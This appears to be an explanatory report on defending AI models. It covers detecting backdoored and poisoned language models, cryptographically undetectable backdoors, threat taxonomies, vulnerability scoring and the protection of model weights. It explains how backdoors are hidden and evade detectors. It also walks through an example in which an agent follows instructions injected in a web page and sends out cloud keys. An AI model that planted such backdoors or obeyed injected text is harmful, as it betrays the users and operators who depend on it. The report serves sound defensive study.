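Another measurement is whether g and u point in the same direction, because the simplest version of the attack makes them identical. The others are the neuron's rank on each length, the size of d, and how closely d matches the direction for a particular token. A statistical model combines the five measurements into a probability that someone edited the checkpoint.

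The detector caught 32 of 35 edited test checkpoints (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). With so few clean checkpoints, the true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%. The edited checkpoints also came from the same three models and the same kind of attack as those used to build the detector. The detector may do much worse against an attacker who spreads the change over more neurons or keeps the vectors at ordinary lengths.

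### Comparing a model with its original

Tampering should be easier to spot if the defender has a trusted copy of the original model. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) covers the case where a company receives a fine-tuned version of a model it already trusts. A script subtracts the old weights from the new ones and produces a one-page list of the tokens most affected by the change. GPT-6 Astra reads this page and a description of the fine-tuning's purpose, then judges whether the model does anything else that affects security.

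The main test used Gemma 3 270M, a small open-weight model. When a prompt contained the trigger, the backdoored versions wrote code that sent web requests to a different address. GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and seven of 320 clean ones (2.2%), and correctly described the change in all 40. When Bulut removed the lines that revealed the new address, GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the 47.

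However, the language model may not have added much. A short script that looked for new words in web addresses also caught 40 models, though it flagged 26 clean ones. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy, averaged over several kinds of case, was 92.8% and the script's was 88.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Running the models worked at least as well as reading their weights. The original and new models processed six ordinary tasks with their correct answers, and a script listed the tokens to which the new model gave at least twice the probability that the original did. From this list, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models. The advantage was much clearer for LoRA adapters, where GPT-6 Astra found 41 of 48 backdoors from the list and none from the weight page. One of the page's two tables was empty because it covered a part of the model that the adapters did not change.

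None of the six tasks contained the trigger, but the backdoor had apparently made the wrong address slightly more likely even on ordinary prompts, too little to change the answers but enough to measure. A test without the trigger can therefore sometimes detect a backdoor by comparing the model's probabilities with those of a clean original. Tests that look only at the model's answers miss the backdoor unless they contain the trigger.

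Both methods relied on knowledge that a real investigator might lack. The example tasks were similar in kind to the backdoored ones, and Bulut had designed the weight page around this type of backdoor. Using the page, GPT-6 Astra detected six of 15 models that sent an extra request and none of 12 that changed a single character of the address. It also did worse when fewer training examples were poisoned, detecting 11 of 16 models when 4% of the examples were poisoned. No attacker in the study knew about the detector or tried to evade it.

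### Clean models that look backdoored

Clean models can learn shortcuts that resemble backdoors. A model trained mostly on images of cows standing on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut like a trigger. Reese and colleagues call these "natural Trojans" and say they often caused false positives. Tanveer had a similar problem with a scanner tested on three backdoored and five clean models. It marked clean models as suspicious because they contained anomalies, even though it had found no triggered action that would confirm a backdoor.

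Natural trojans also complicate trigger search. If a scanner finds a string that makes a model misbehave, an engineer can confirm the fault by trying the string, which is an advantage over an unexplained score computed from the weights. But the string does not prove that anyone planted the fault.

TrojAI also found that good results on one set of models may not carry over to another. Four detectors were perfect on a set of language models whose backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing. In an earlier test with question-answering models, weaker backdoors made much less difference. An attacker who needs only one success in many attempts could accept a less reliable backdoor if it were harder to detect.

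The programme did not test agents, advanced reasoning models or models with more than about seven billion weights. Reese and colleagues say the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of newer attacks make traditional detection methods obsolete for today's large language models. That judgement seems too sweeping given the scanner's results on models with up to 14 billion weights, although those backdoors were simple.

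### How many flagged models would have backdoors

A false positive rate of 9.7% may be tolerable to a company that checks one model, but not to a hub that checks a million. Let p be the share of models with backdoors, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f its false positive rate. The share of flagged models that really have backdoors is:

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose one model in 10,000 has a backdoor. Among a million models, a detector with the rates in the Lazarus study would catch about 91 of the 100 backdoored ones, but it would also flag 9.7% of the 999,900 clean ones, or about 96,990. Only about one in 1,060 flagged models would have a backdoor.

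If one model in 100 had a backdoor, the detector would catch 9,140 of 10,000 and wrongly flag 96,030, so 8.7% of the flagged models would have backdoors. The table adds the same calculation for two other tests:

| Test | Backdoored models per million | Caught | Clean models flagged | Share of flagged models with backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazarus detector | 100 | 91 | 96,990 | 0.09% |
| Lazarus detector | 10,000 | 9,140 | 96,030 | 8.7% |
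| Weight page read by GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 85 | 21,873 | 0.4% |
| Weight page read by GPT-6 Astra | 10,000 | 8,511 | 21,656 | 28% |
| Direct audit by GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 73 | 9,708 | 0.7% |
| Direct audit by GPT-6 Astra | 10,000 | 7,281 | 9,612 | 43% |

The direct audit catches the fewest backdoored models, but the models it flags are the most likely to be backdoored, because a low false positive rate matters more than a high detection rate when backdoors are rare. However, its figures depend on a single false alarm, and a million audits of up to two hours each would take up to two million hours. All the rows also assume that the tests would work as well on a hub's varied models as they did on the researchers' own.

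If one model in 10,000 were backdoored, the Lazarus detector would need a false positive rate of about one in 11,000 for even half of its flags to be right. Researchers would have to test tens of thousands of clean models to show that a detector had a rate that low, and Bulut used only just over 1,200.

A scan can still be useful as a first filter. Among the models that the Lazarus detector passed, the share with backdoors would fall from one in 10,000 to about one in 105,000. But a hub that removed every flagged model would take down almost a tenth of its catalogue to catch 91 backdoors, so it would need an easy second test for flagged models.

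### What cryptography says about undetectable backdoors

Better detectors could reduce these errors, but there may be backdoors that no detector can find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied classifiers that give one of two answers. Their attacker trains a classifier for a client and keeps a secret key, with which the attacker can change the answer to any input by altering the input slightly. They proved two main results, both assuming that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems.

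One result shows that an attacker can hide a backdoor from a client who can only send the classifier inputs and see its answers. The attacker adds a check that changes the classifier's answer if the input contains a valid digital signature, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. To find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, the client would have to forge a signature. The method works with any classifier, but a client who could read the weights might find the check.

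The other result holds even if the client has the weights and the training data. It covers a method called random Fourier features, which describes an input x using many functions of the form:

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

An honest trainer chooses each vector gᵢ at random. The attacker instead chooses vectors for which gᵢ · k is close to a whole number plus one half, where k is a secret vector. Adding k to an input then shifts each cosine by about half a turn, reversing its sign and therefore the classifier's answer. Without k, no efficient test can distinguish the attacker's vectors from random ones if a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. Cryptographers have good reason to think it is hard, because solving it would also solve difficult problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for simple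 neural networks with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

Researchers have since built the Fourier-feature backdoor and run statistical tests on it, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes. Such tests can expose a faulty implementation, but the claim that the backdoor is undetectable depends on the proof, because a test that nobody has tried might still detect it.

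If their assumptions hold, the proofs rule out a detector that is guaranteed to work on every kind of model. They support much weaker conclusions about the language models that people download. Those models have many layers, and training changes nearly all their weights, whereas the Fourier-feature method leaves its random vectors fixed. The signature idea is easier to extend to a language model that a customer can only query, although the formal result is about classifiers.

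The proofs also do not show that an ordinary poisoning attack is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning would probably fail their stricter test, because existing methods can detect the statistical traces it leaves.

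## How the main frameworks classify the threats

Someone who finds a backdoor in a downloaded model has to report it in terms that the hub, the developer and other users will recognise. Several organisations publish frameworks that supply such terms, but the frameworks classify threats differently. One may label an attack by what the victim loses, and another by the step the attacker was carrying out. The same incident can therefore have several correct labels, and some incidents don't fit any label well.

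### NIST's taxonomy

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current final edition of NIST's taxonomy, classify each attack by five features:

- the type of AI system, which is either predictive (such as an image classifier) or generative
- the stage of the system's life cycle at which the attack takes place
- the attacker's goal, meaning the property of the system that the attacker wants to violate
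- the attacker's capabilities and access
- what the attacker knows about the system

The index of attacks is mostly organized by the third feature, the attacker's goal. It groups attacks on generative systems under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse, and gives each attack an identifier, such as NISTAML.023 for backdoor poisoning. A fifth heading, supply-chain attacks, describes the attacker's route instead. Some attacks could therefore go under two headings. For example, putting poisoned examples into a supplier's dataset is a supply-chain attack that also violates the model's integrity. Vassilev and colleagues discuss data poisoning in their section on supply-chain attacks, but their index lists it under availability and integrity.

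Many attacks appear more than once. Prompt injection comes under all four goals, because an attacker can use it to disrupt a service, change its output, extract private data or get around its restrictions. The generative index has 20 entries but only 13 different identifiers, so a count of incidents by heading would include some of them several times. The name "model poisoning", by contrast, has three identifiers, for attacks on availability, integrity and the supply chain. In June 2025 NIST reported an error on the first page of Vassilev and colleagues' index, so people who cite the identifiers should check the correction.

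The index has no entry for a model file that runs code when someone opens it, or for a stolen password. NIST deliberately left such attacks to older cybersecurity taxonomies, but a company that used this index as its only checklist would overlook the kinds of attack with the most known victims. The entry closest to the theft of the example company's cloud keys is "compromising connected resources", which NIST lists under privacy.

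### What the 2026 draft changes

The 2025 edition's section on agent security took up less than a page. Its draft successor, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues' 2026 *Adversarial Machine Learning* (SP 2400-102 E2026), concentrates on agents. All five of the draft's authors worked on the 2025 edition. The draft's abstract gives the same sorting features as before, including life-cycle stage and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, so the draft seems to extend the old scheme to agents without replacing it.

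The 2025 edition had one index for predictive systems and another for generative ones. In its announcement of the draft, NIST names a general index of attacks and a new one for attacks on agents. A separate index makes agent attacks easier to find and cite. It could also add to the double counting, since an agent is usually a generative model with tools, and the same injected instruction could belong in both indexes. NIST may change the entries after comments close on 18 December, so the 2025 identifiers are still safer to cite.

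The draft also uses "super intelligence (SI)" where the 2025 edition used "artificial intelligence (AI)". On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the older term (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*), though existing legal definitions stay the same for now. The new wording does not reflect a change in NIST's view of what these systems can do. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies still write "AI" and that "superintelligence" normally refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

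The draft uses "agentic SI system" for what most other publications call an AI agent. A search for "AI" in NIST's newer documents may miss relevant ones, although the draft's web page still has "artificial intelligence" among its keywords.

### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, kept by MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. Both catalogues group attackers' methods by the step of an attack they serve. A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at one step, such as getting into a system or stealing data from it, and a technique is a way of achieving it.

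This arrangement suits incidents that cross from the model to the software around it. The incident at the example company would become a sequence:

1. The attacker hides instructions in a web page, and the agent follows them (prompt injection).
2. The agent runs a command that sends the cloud keys to the attacker (exfiltration).
3. The attacker logs in with the keys (use of valid accounts).
4. The attacker replaces the fine-tuned weights with an altered copy (manipulation of an AI model).

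NIST's index has entries for the injected text and the altered weights but none for the login between them. In ATLAS, an investigator can record all four steps and look for the one that would have been easiest to stop. But ATLAS does not assign the attack a single type, which someone compiling statistics would need.

Each ATLAS technique also has a maturity level, which MITRE added in September 2025. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a "feasible" technique as one that has worked in a research or academic setting. A "demonstrated" technique has worked in an exercise against a realistic system, and a "realized" one has been part of a real attack. The levels help readers distinguish attacks that exist only in research papers from those that criminals use, but they don't show how often anyone uses a technique, since a single real case is enough for the highest level.

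The catalogue has grown quickly:

| | Version 5.0.0 (September 2025) | Version 5.1.0 (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 15 | 16 |
| Techniques | 66 | 84 |
| Sub-techniques | 46 | 56 |
| Mitigations | 26 | 32 |
| Case studies | 33 | 42 |

The November figures come from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, which also mentions version 5.4.0 in February 2026. Another update followed in April, and MITRE has moved to monthly releases, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026). A company that labels its incidents with ATLAS techniques should therefore record the version it used.

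Many of the extra techniques came from a project in which 16 organisations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and several banks, helped MITRE extend its coverage of language models and agents. Their addition is not evidence that attacks became more common. The catalogue is probably most thorough on the problems that such contributors encounter or study.

### The OWASP lists and Cisco's framework

OWASP writes mainly for people who build applications, and its lists are much shorter, with ten entries each. Each entry describes a risk, gives examples and suggests ways to prevent it. The lists below are the 2025 edition for language-model applications and the first list for agents, which OWASP published in December 2025 as its 2026 edition. Entries in the same row are not equivalent.

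| | Language-model applications (2025) | Agentic applications (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Tool misuse and exploitation |
| 3 | Supply chain | Identity and privilege abuse |
| 4 | Data and model poisoning | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| 5 | Improper output handling | Unexpected code execution |
| 6 | Excessive agency | Memory and context poisoning |
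| 7 | System prompt leakage | Insecure inter-agent communication |
| 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Cascading failures |
| 9 | Misinformation | Human-agent trust exploitation |
| 10 | Unbounded consumption | Rogue agents |

The entries are of different kinds. Prompt injection is a method of attack, excessive agency is a design mistake, and misinformation is an outcome that may involve no attacker. This hardly matters to a development team, which has to deal with all of them, but it makes the lists a poor basis for counting incidents, because one incident can fall under several entries. The Cline incident, for example, began with prompt injection, succeeded because an automated job had more power than it needed, and ended as a supply-chain attack on Cline's users.

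"Poisoning" also means different things in the two lists. In the list for language-model applications, it means tampering with the model or its training data. In the list for agents, it means putting false information in an agent's memory or in material the agent retrieves, such as the invented travel company that Forcepoint's assistant saved as a fact. Deleting that entry repairs the agent, but the owner of a model trained on poisoned data may have to replace the model.

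Cisco's *Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework*, published in December 2025, sorts threats first by the attacker's objective and then by technique. Techniques divide further into sub-techniques and procedures, which are specific ways of carrying them out. The framework covers harmful output as well as attacks on the system, so a company can use it to classify both a jailbreak that produces dangerous advice and a theft of its data, which separate teams often handle.

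An objective in Cisco's scheme is broader than a tactic in ATLAS, which covers only one step of an attack. Cisco lists supply-chain compromise as an objective, though attackers rarely want that for its own sake. The people who compromised LiteLLM, for example, apparently wanted access to AI models. Cisco's separate taxonomy of supply-chain threats is useful for a company that downloads models and packages because it gives more detail than NIST's single supply-chain entry.

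### How CVE and CWE record software flaws

Most security teams track flaws through two older systems. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly known vulnerability an identifier, so that suppliers, customers and scanning tools can all refer to the same flaw. Authorised organisations, including many software companies, assign the identifiers. Each has a record that describes the flaw and names the affected product and versions.

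CWE, or Common Weakness Enumeration, classifies the kinds of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. CWE-502, for example, covers deserialisation of untrusted data in any product. One instance is CVE-2025-32434, a flaw in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier that allowed a model file to run code even when the user had turned on `weights_only`. Version 2.6 fixed it.

A company can act on the PyTorch record in minutes by checking which version it runs and installing the update. A record for a backdoored checkpoint would be much harder to write and to use.

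One difficulty is identifying the product, because uploaders can replace the files in a model repository without changing the version number. A cryptographic hash would identify one exact file, but fine-tuning the model or converting it to lower precision changes the hash and may leave the backdoor intact. A record based on hashes would therefore miss the fine-tuned versions of flagged models that Nguyen and colleagues found.

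The evidence is also weaker. A researcher who reports a software flaw can usually show which input triggers it and which lines of code are responsible, but one who has only a suspicious detector score can show neither. Even a string that reliably makes the model misbehave might be a natural trojan that nobody planted. There may also be no fixed version to recommend, so the only advice would be to stop using the model.

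CVE can still cover some deliberate backdoors. In 2024 someone hid malicious code in xz Utils, a widely used set of compression tools, and the code received the identifier CVE-2024-3094. The record could list two affected versions, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, and users could return to an earlier one. If an insider tampered with one release of a well-known model, its developer could publish a similar record. Such records would be less practical for the many modified copies that strangers upload to model hubs.

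CWE has a similar difficulty, because most entries describe mistakes in designing or writing a product, while a backdoor in the weights is deliberate. The closest entry, CWE-506, covers embedded malicious code. Weights contain no code in the usual sense, but someone who accepts Google's view that "models are code" could argue that the entry covers a backdoor in them.

Prompt injection has its own entry, CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". The title follows that of the SQL injection entry, which also describes a failure to neutralise input. David C objected to this comparison. The CWE entry is a useful label, but a developer should not infer from its name that complete neutralisation is possible.

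### Three cases in seven schemes

Suppose the example company buys a dataset that contains poisoned examples, opens a downloaded model file that runs malicious code, and installs a package that an attacker published with a stolen release credential. To show the differences, the table gives the closest category for each case. Another analyst could reasonably choose different categories for some of them.

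| Scheme | Poisoned dataset | Model file that runs code | Stolen release credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, 2025 edition | Data, targeted or backdoor poisoning | No specific entry in the index | No entry in the index |
| MITRE ATLAS | Poison training data | Unsafe AI artifacts | Valid accounts, then AI supply chain compromise |
| OWASP, language-model applications (2025) | Data and model poisoning | Supply chain, or data and model poisoning | Supply chain |
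| OWASP, agentic applications (2026) | No close match, unless it counts as a supply-chain problem | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities, or identity and privilege abuse |
| Cisco | Training-data poisoning | Supply-chain compromise | Supply-chain compromise |
| CVE | Usually no record | A record if the loader has a flaw | Usually no record of the theft |
| CWE | No close match | CWE-502, deserialisation of untrusted data | CWE-522, insufficiently protected credentials |

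The AI frameworks classify poisoned datasets best, and CVE and CWE classify them worst. The ranking is nearly reversed for malicious model files. CWE has an exact name for the weakness that such a file exploits, while NIST's index has none and OWASP's list for language-model applications has two entries that fit. That overlap is deliberate, since OWASP's entry on poisoning also warns about malicious code in pickle files. But a company's count of poisoning incidents will depend on whether its analysts include those files.

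CVE records software flaws, so its treatment of a malicious model file depends on whether the loader had a bug. If a bug let the file past a restricted loader, that bug can have a record. If the user opened the file with an ordinary pickle loader, the loader worked as designed and there is no new flaw to record, though the damage to the user may be the same.

The stolen credential is the hardest case for the AI frameworks to classify, because they mostly classify what the attacker did with it. "Supply chain" fairly describes what happened to the users who installed LiteLLM's malicious release, but not how the attacker was able to publish it. OWASP's entry on identity and privilege abuse comes closer, because LiteLLM's agent tool held a far more powerful token than it needed. An investigator would probably combine ATLAS with ATT&CK to describe the whole intrusion.

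Malicious chat templates also fit these schemes badly. They affect the model as prompt injection does, but arrive in a downloaded model, like a poisoned checkpoint. NIST's supply-chain heading contains only model poisoning, and changing a template does not alter the weights. The five models that Malspark found could be counted as prompt attacks or as supply-chain attacks, so the same discovery could support two different views of the main danger. Incident totals can help settle that dispute only if readers know how the compilers classified such cases.

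### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

All the schemes above are voluntary. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, makes some defences a legal duty. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must withstand attempts by unauthorised people to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for several kinds of attack. The article names two kinds of poisoning:

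- Data poisoning is an attempt to manipulate the training dataset.
- Model poisoning is an attempt to manipulate "pre-trained components used in training".

The article also mentions inputs designed to make a model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

The second definition clearly covers a backdoored checkpoint that a provider downloads and fine-tunes. It is less clear whether it covers the same checkpoint put into service without further training, because the checkpoint might not count as a component "used in training". The general duty to resist unauthorised changes might still apply in that case, and it is also the provision that best fits the use of a stolen credential. Article 15 does not mention prompt injection, but a malicious instruction could count as an input designed to make the model err.

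The words "where appropriate" give providers wide discretion, and the article requires no specific detection rate or test. This may be unavoidable while detectors for learned backdoors are so unreliable. A provider could more easily show that it had checked where its data and models came from, limited who could change them and prepared a clean copy to restore.

Many systems used in recruitment, education, credit decisions and critical infrastructure count as high-risk. A tool that screens CVs, like the one in David C's example of indirect prompt injection, would normally be covered, but the example company's coding assistant probably would not.

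These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses and a year later for AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The 2026 amendments, part of the Digital Omnibus package, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Most systems on the market by then will come under the rules only if their designs change significantly afterwards.

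## How practitioners rank the threats

A security team that can name a threat still has to decide which one to deal with first. Suppose the example company learns in one week that its model server has a flaw, that strangers can file bug reports its agent will read, and that a scanner has flagged its downloaded model. The team could rank these problems in several ways, and each way favours different threats:

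| Ranking by | Main question | What tends to come first |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How easy is an attack, and how much damage would it do? | Software flaws that let outsiders run code |
| Likelihood | Is anyone exploiting this, or about to? | Known flaws in widely used software |
| Exposure | Who can reach the weak point? | Open servers, and agents that read strangers' text |
| Attacker | Who would want to do this, and what are they capable of? | Theft and sabotage by states and insiders |

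No Starch Press recommends ranking threats by combining severity with probability. It says a start-up whose product relies on another company's model will have a very different list from a multinational that sells AI to businesses with strict security requirements.

### Two scores worked by hand

The usual measure of severity is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), published by FIRST, an association of incident-response teams. Its base score runs from 0 to 10 and covers the qualities of a flaw that stay the same over time and from one user to another. Version 4.0 has replaced version 3.1, but the older version is easier to work by hand. According to NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, the score for a flaw whose effects stay within one component is:

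Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Base score = Impact + Exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

C, I and A stand for loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The other abbreviations cover where the attacker has to be (AV), how complex the attack is (AC), what privileges it requires (PR) and whether a user has to take some action (UI). The analyst picks a level for each, and each level has a fixed number.

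The table scores a flaw in a model server that anyone can attack without logging in, and a flaw that lets a malicious model file run code when a user opens it:

| | Model server | Model file |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network, 0.85 | Local, 0.55 |
| Attack complexity | Low, 0.77 | Low, 0.77 |
| Privileges required | None, 0.85 | None, 0.85 |
| User interaction | None, 0.85 | Required, 0.62 |
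| C, I and A | High, 0.56 each | High, 0.56 each |
| Impact | 5.87 | 5.87 |
| Exploitability | 3.89 | 1.83 |
| Base score | 9.8 | 7.8 |

Both attacks have the same impact because they give the intruder full control. The file attack scores two points lower because it runs on the victim's own machine and only after the victim opens something.

Analysts can disagree about these choices. An analyst who classifies the attack as a network attack, because the file came from the internet, would score it 8.8. If the company's software downloads and opens models automatically, no user has to act and the score rises to 9.8.

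### Why a backdoored checkpoint has no natural score

Practitioners disagree much more about how to score a backdoored checkpoint. The model arrives by download, but the trigger might come later from a web page, a user's request or the date. The attack is complex if the attacker has to get a rare phrase in front of the model, and easy if the trigger is a common file path. The impact depends on what the model is connected to. A backdoor that writes a command may only produce a strange answer in a chat window, but at the example company it could let an attacker steal the cloud keys.

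A cautious analyst might choose local access, high complexity (0.44), required user interaction and a low loss of integrity (0.22), with no other loss. These choices give an impact of 1.41, an exploitability of 1.05 and a base score of 2.5. Another analyst, scoring the same file with the company's agent in mind, could choose the same levels as for the model server and get 9.8.

CVSS also assumes that the flaw exists. An optional adjustment for confidence in the report multiplies the score by 0.92 at its lowest setting, which would reduce 9.8 to 9.1. That reduction is far too small for a model flagged by a detector, because most flagged models may be clean.

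### Predicted and known exploitation

Severity is a weak indicator of whether anyone will exploit a vulnerability. FIRST also runs the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that someone will exploit a published vulnerability in the next 30 days. A statistical model calculates the estimates from each vulnerability's characteristics and records of past attacks, and FIRST updates them daily. If 100 vulnerabilities each have a score of 0.05, attackers can be expected to exploit about five of them within 30 days.

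EPSS can reverse a ranking by severity. If the EPSS score were 0.002 for the server flaw and 0.2 for the file flaw, the team would have good reason to fix the file flaw first. But the score covers attacks anywhere in the world and doesn't account for whether the company's own server is open to the internet, so the team has to judge exposure separately.

CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities lists flaws that attackers have already used. When CISA started the catalogue in 2021, it ordered civilian federal agencies to fix the listed flaws by set deadlines. For a company with thousands of unpatched flaws, the catalogue is a sensible place to start.

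Both tools depend on CVE identifiers, which backdoored checkpoints usually lack. A team that sorts its work by EPSS score will therefore rarely see a backdoor near the top of the list, even if backdoor attacks become common. A missing score means that nobody has estimated the likelihood of exploitation, but it is easy to mistake for a low score.

### OWASP's score for agents

OWASP has tried to adapt severity scores to agents. Version 0.8 of its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which OWASP released in March 2026, starts from a CVSS 4.0 base score B and raises it according to how powerful the agent is:

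AIVSS = [B + (10 − B) × (F/10) × T] × M

F is the sum of the scores for ten features of the agent, such as acting without approval, having broad tools and keeping long-term memory. Each score is 0, 0.5 or 1. T is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an attack and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. M is 1 with weak defences and falls to 0.67 with strong ones.

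In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually steers an online assistant into giving inaccurate answers. The base score is 2.1 and F is 6.5:

2.1 + 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 7.08, reported as 7.1

OWASP interprets this large increase as a sign that the company should restrict the agent, because patching the underlying flaw would achieve little. That advice is useful, but the final score is less useful for ranking. A malicious software library with a base score of 9.3 and the same F gets 9.7, so a 7.2-point gap in base scores shrinks to 2.6. With those settings, even a flaw with a base score of zero would get 6.3.

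All ten of OWASP's examples score between 7.1 and 10.0, and seven are "Critical". OWASP says the adjustment can significantly change the order of a list, but apart from ties, only one pair of its examples changes places. Both are Critical, and OWASP advises teams to treat scores in the same band as equivalent.

The formula also gives little weight to real attacks. Moving from a demonstration to active exploitation raises T by only 0.03, which adds at most 0.3 points to the score. OWASP's reason is that attackers can very quickly turn a published demonstration against an agent into a working attack. That is plausible for prompt injection, where the attack may be a sentence of English, but less so for a backdoor, which an attacker still has to get into a victim's model.

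AIVSS doesn't solve the problem of scoring the backdoored checkpoint, because it starts from a CVSS score. With F at 6.5 and T at 0.97, the two analysts' base scores of 2.5 and 9.8 would become 7.2 and 9.9. The scores would be much closer, but the analysts would not have resolved their disagreement. OWASP is also working on decision trees, which lead a team through a series of questions to an action. These may suit backdoors better, because a team can answer "we don't know" without having to turn that answer into a number.

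### What companies pay to hear about

Bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, put a price on some of these threats. Microsoft's bounty rules are especially informative because they once covered backdoors.

Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) included data poisoning in guidance to help Microsoft's engineers decide which AI flaws were urgent. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) created a category called model manipulation. A backdoor fell into this category if a researcher could show that it persisted into the final model and that specific inputs triggered it. Direct changes to stored weights came under an older category, tampering.

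In December 2024 Microsoft offered up to $30,000 for reports of model manipulation in its Copilot assistant, and the same for inference manipulation, which includes prompt injection. On 16 September 2025 it removed model manipulation from the list of awards, according to the revision history of Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*. The top award for inference manipulation is now $8,000, while unsafe deserialisation and code injection can each earn $30,000.

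Microsoft's severity ratings are more even than the price list, which seems to favour the software view. Microsoft rates a prompt injection as critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data or act on that user's behalf without the victim clicking anything. If a click is needed, the rating drops to "important". Extracting confidential weights by querying a model is also rated critical. The classification no longer has an entry for poisoning or backdoors.

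Bounty prices are a poor measure of danger. Researchers test Copilot through personal accounts without access to its training data, so few could have reported a poisoned model. Microsoft pays the highest award a report qualifies for, so a prompt injection that leads to code execution might earn more than $8,000. A company can also cut a bounty because it already receives plenty of reports. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* describes a sharp rise in AI-driven reports in the first half of 2026. Over the year to June, Microsoft paid more than $20 million for 2,531 reports, or about $7,900 each. Meanwhile, Microsoft's own researchers were studying backdoors in detail, as the work on Lazarus shows.

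Other companies' rules are often less clear. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) sorted 264 vendors by their attitude to reports of AI flaws. Only 46 clarified how they handled such reports, while 115 were silent and 103 were restrictive, so someone who finds a backdoor in a vendor's model may have no clear way to report it. The researchers also compared the policies with 1,130 incidents and 359 academic papers, and concluded that bounty rules had lagged behind both.

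Anthropic has drafted a five-level severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It rates how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to find and use. The scale covers misuse of a model by its own users but not backdoors.

### RAND's security levels

Scores for individual flaws are less useful to a company that expects a determined attacker, who will look for another way in if the first one fails. RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, started with the attacker instead. It defined five security levels by the attacks that a system should be able to withstand:

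| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attempts |
| 2 | Professionals making moderate-effort or untargeted attempts |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting unpatched software and bribery to a military takeover. The experts helped estimate how feasible each method would be for each class of attacker, on a scale of 1 to 5. Eight methods were probably feasible only for states, so a developer who wants to reach security level 4 or 5 has to plan for attacks that an ordinary company can ignore.

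Each level comes with recommended measures. One at level 4 is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the system that stores the weights. This works because the weights of a leading model are so large, and it would do little to protect something as small as a password. If the weights took up one terabyte and the connection carried one megabyte a second, copying them would take more than 11 days.

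RAND later applied the approach to research secrets. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) proposed five parallel levels for protecting the methods that improve models, and identified 44 ways to steal them. Limiting data transfer helps little here, because an employee can give away an important idea in a short conversation. They mainly recommend dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo has also proposed a national effort to reach the highest level for weights. Some of the required buildings and hardware take years to prepare.

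### Why a frontier developer's list is different

The example company's fine-tuned weights are worth something to a thief, but probably less than its source code. A frontier developer, one that builds the most capable models, may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars or more on weights that nobody else has. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief who copies the weights gets the result of that spending and can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. The developer can't cancel the copy as it could a stolen key.

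States have reasons to want such weights and the means to go after them. The public record probably understates this threat. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Cost estimates can also be misleading. A company might assume that nobody would spend $500,000 on a browser exploit to attack it, but a state that already owns the exploit can reuse it for much less.

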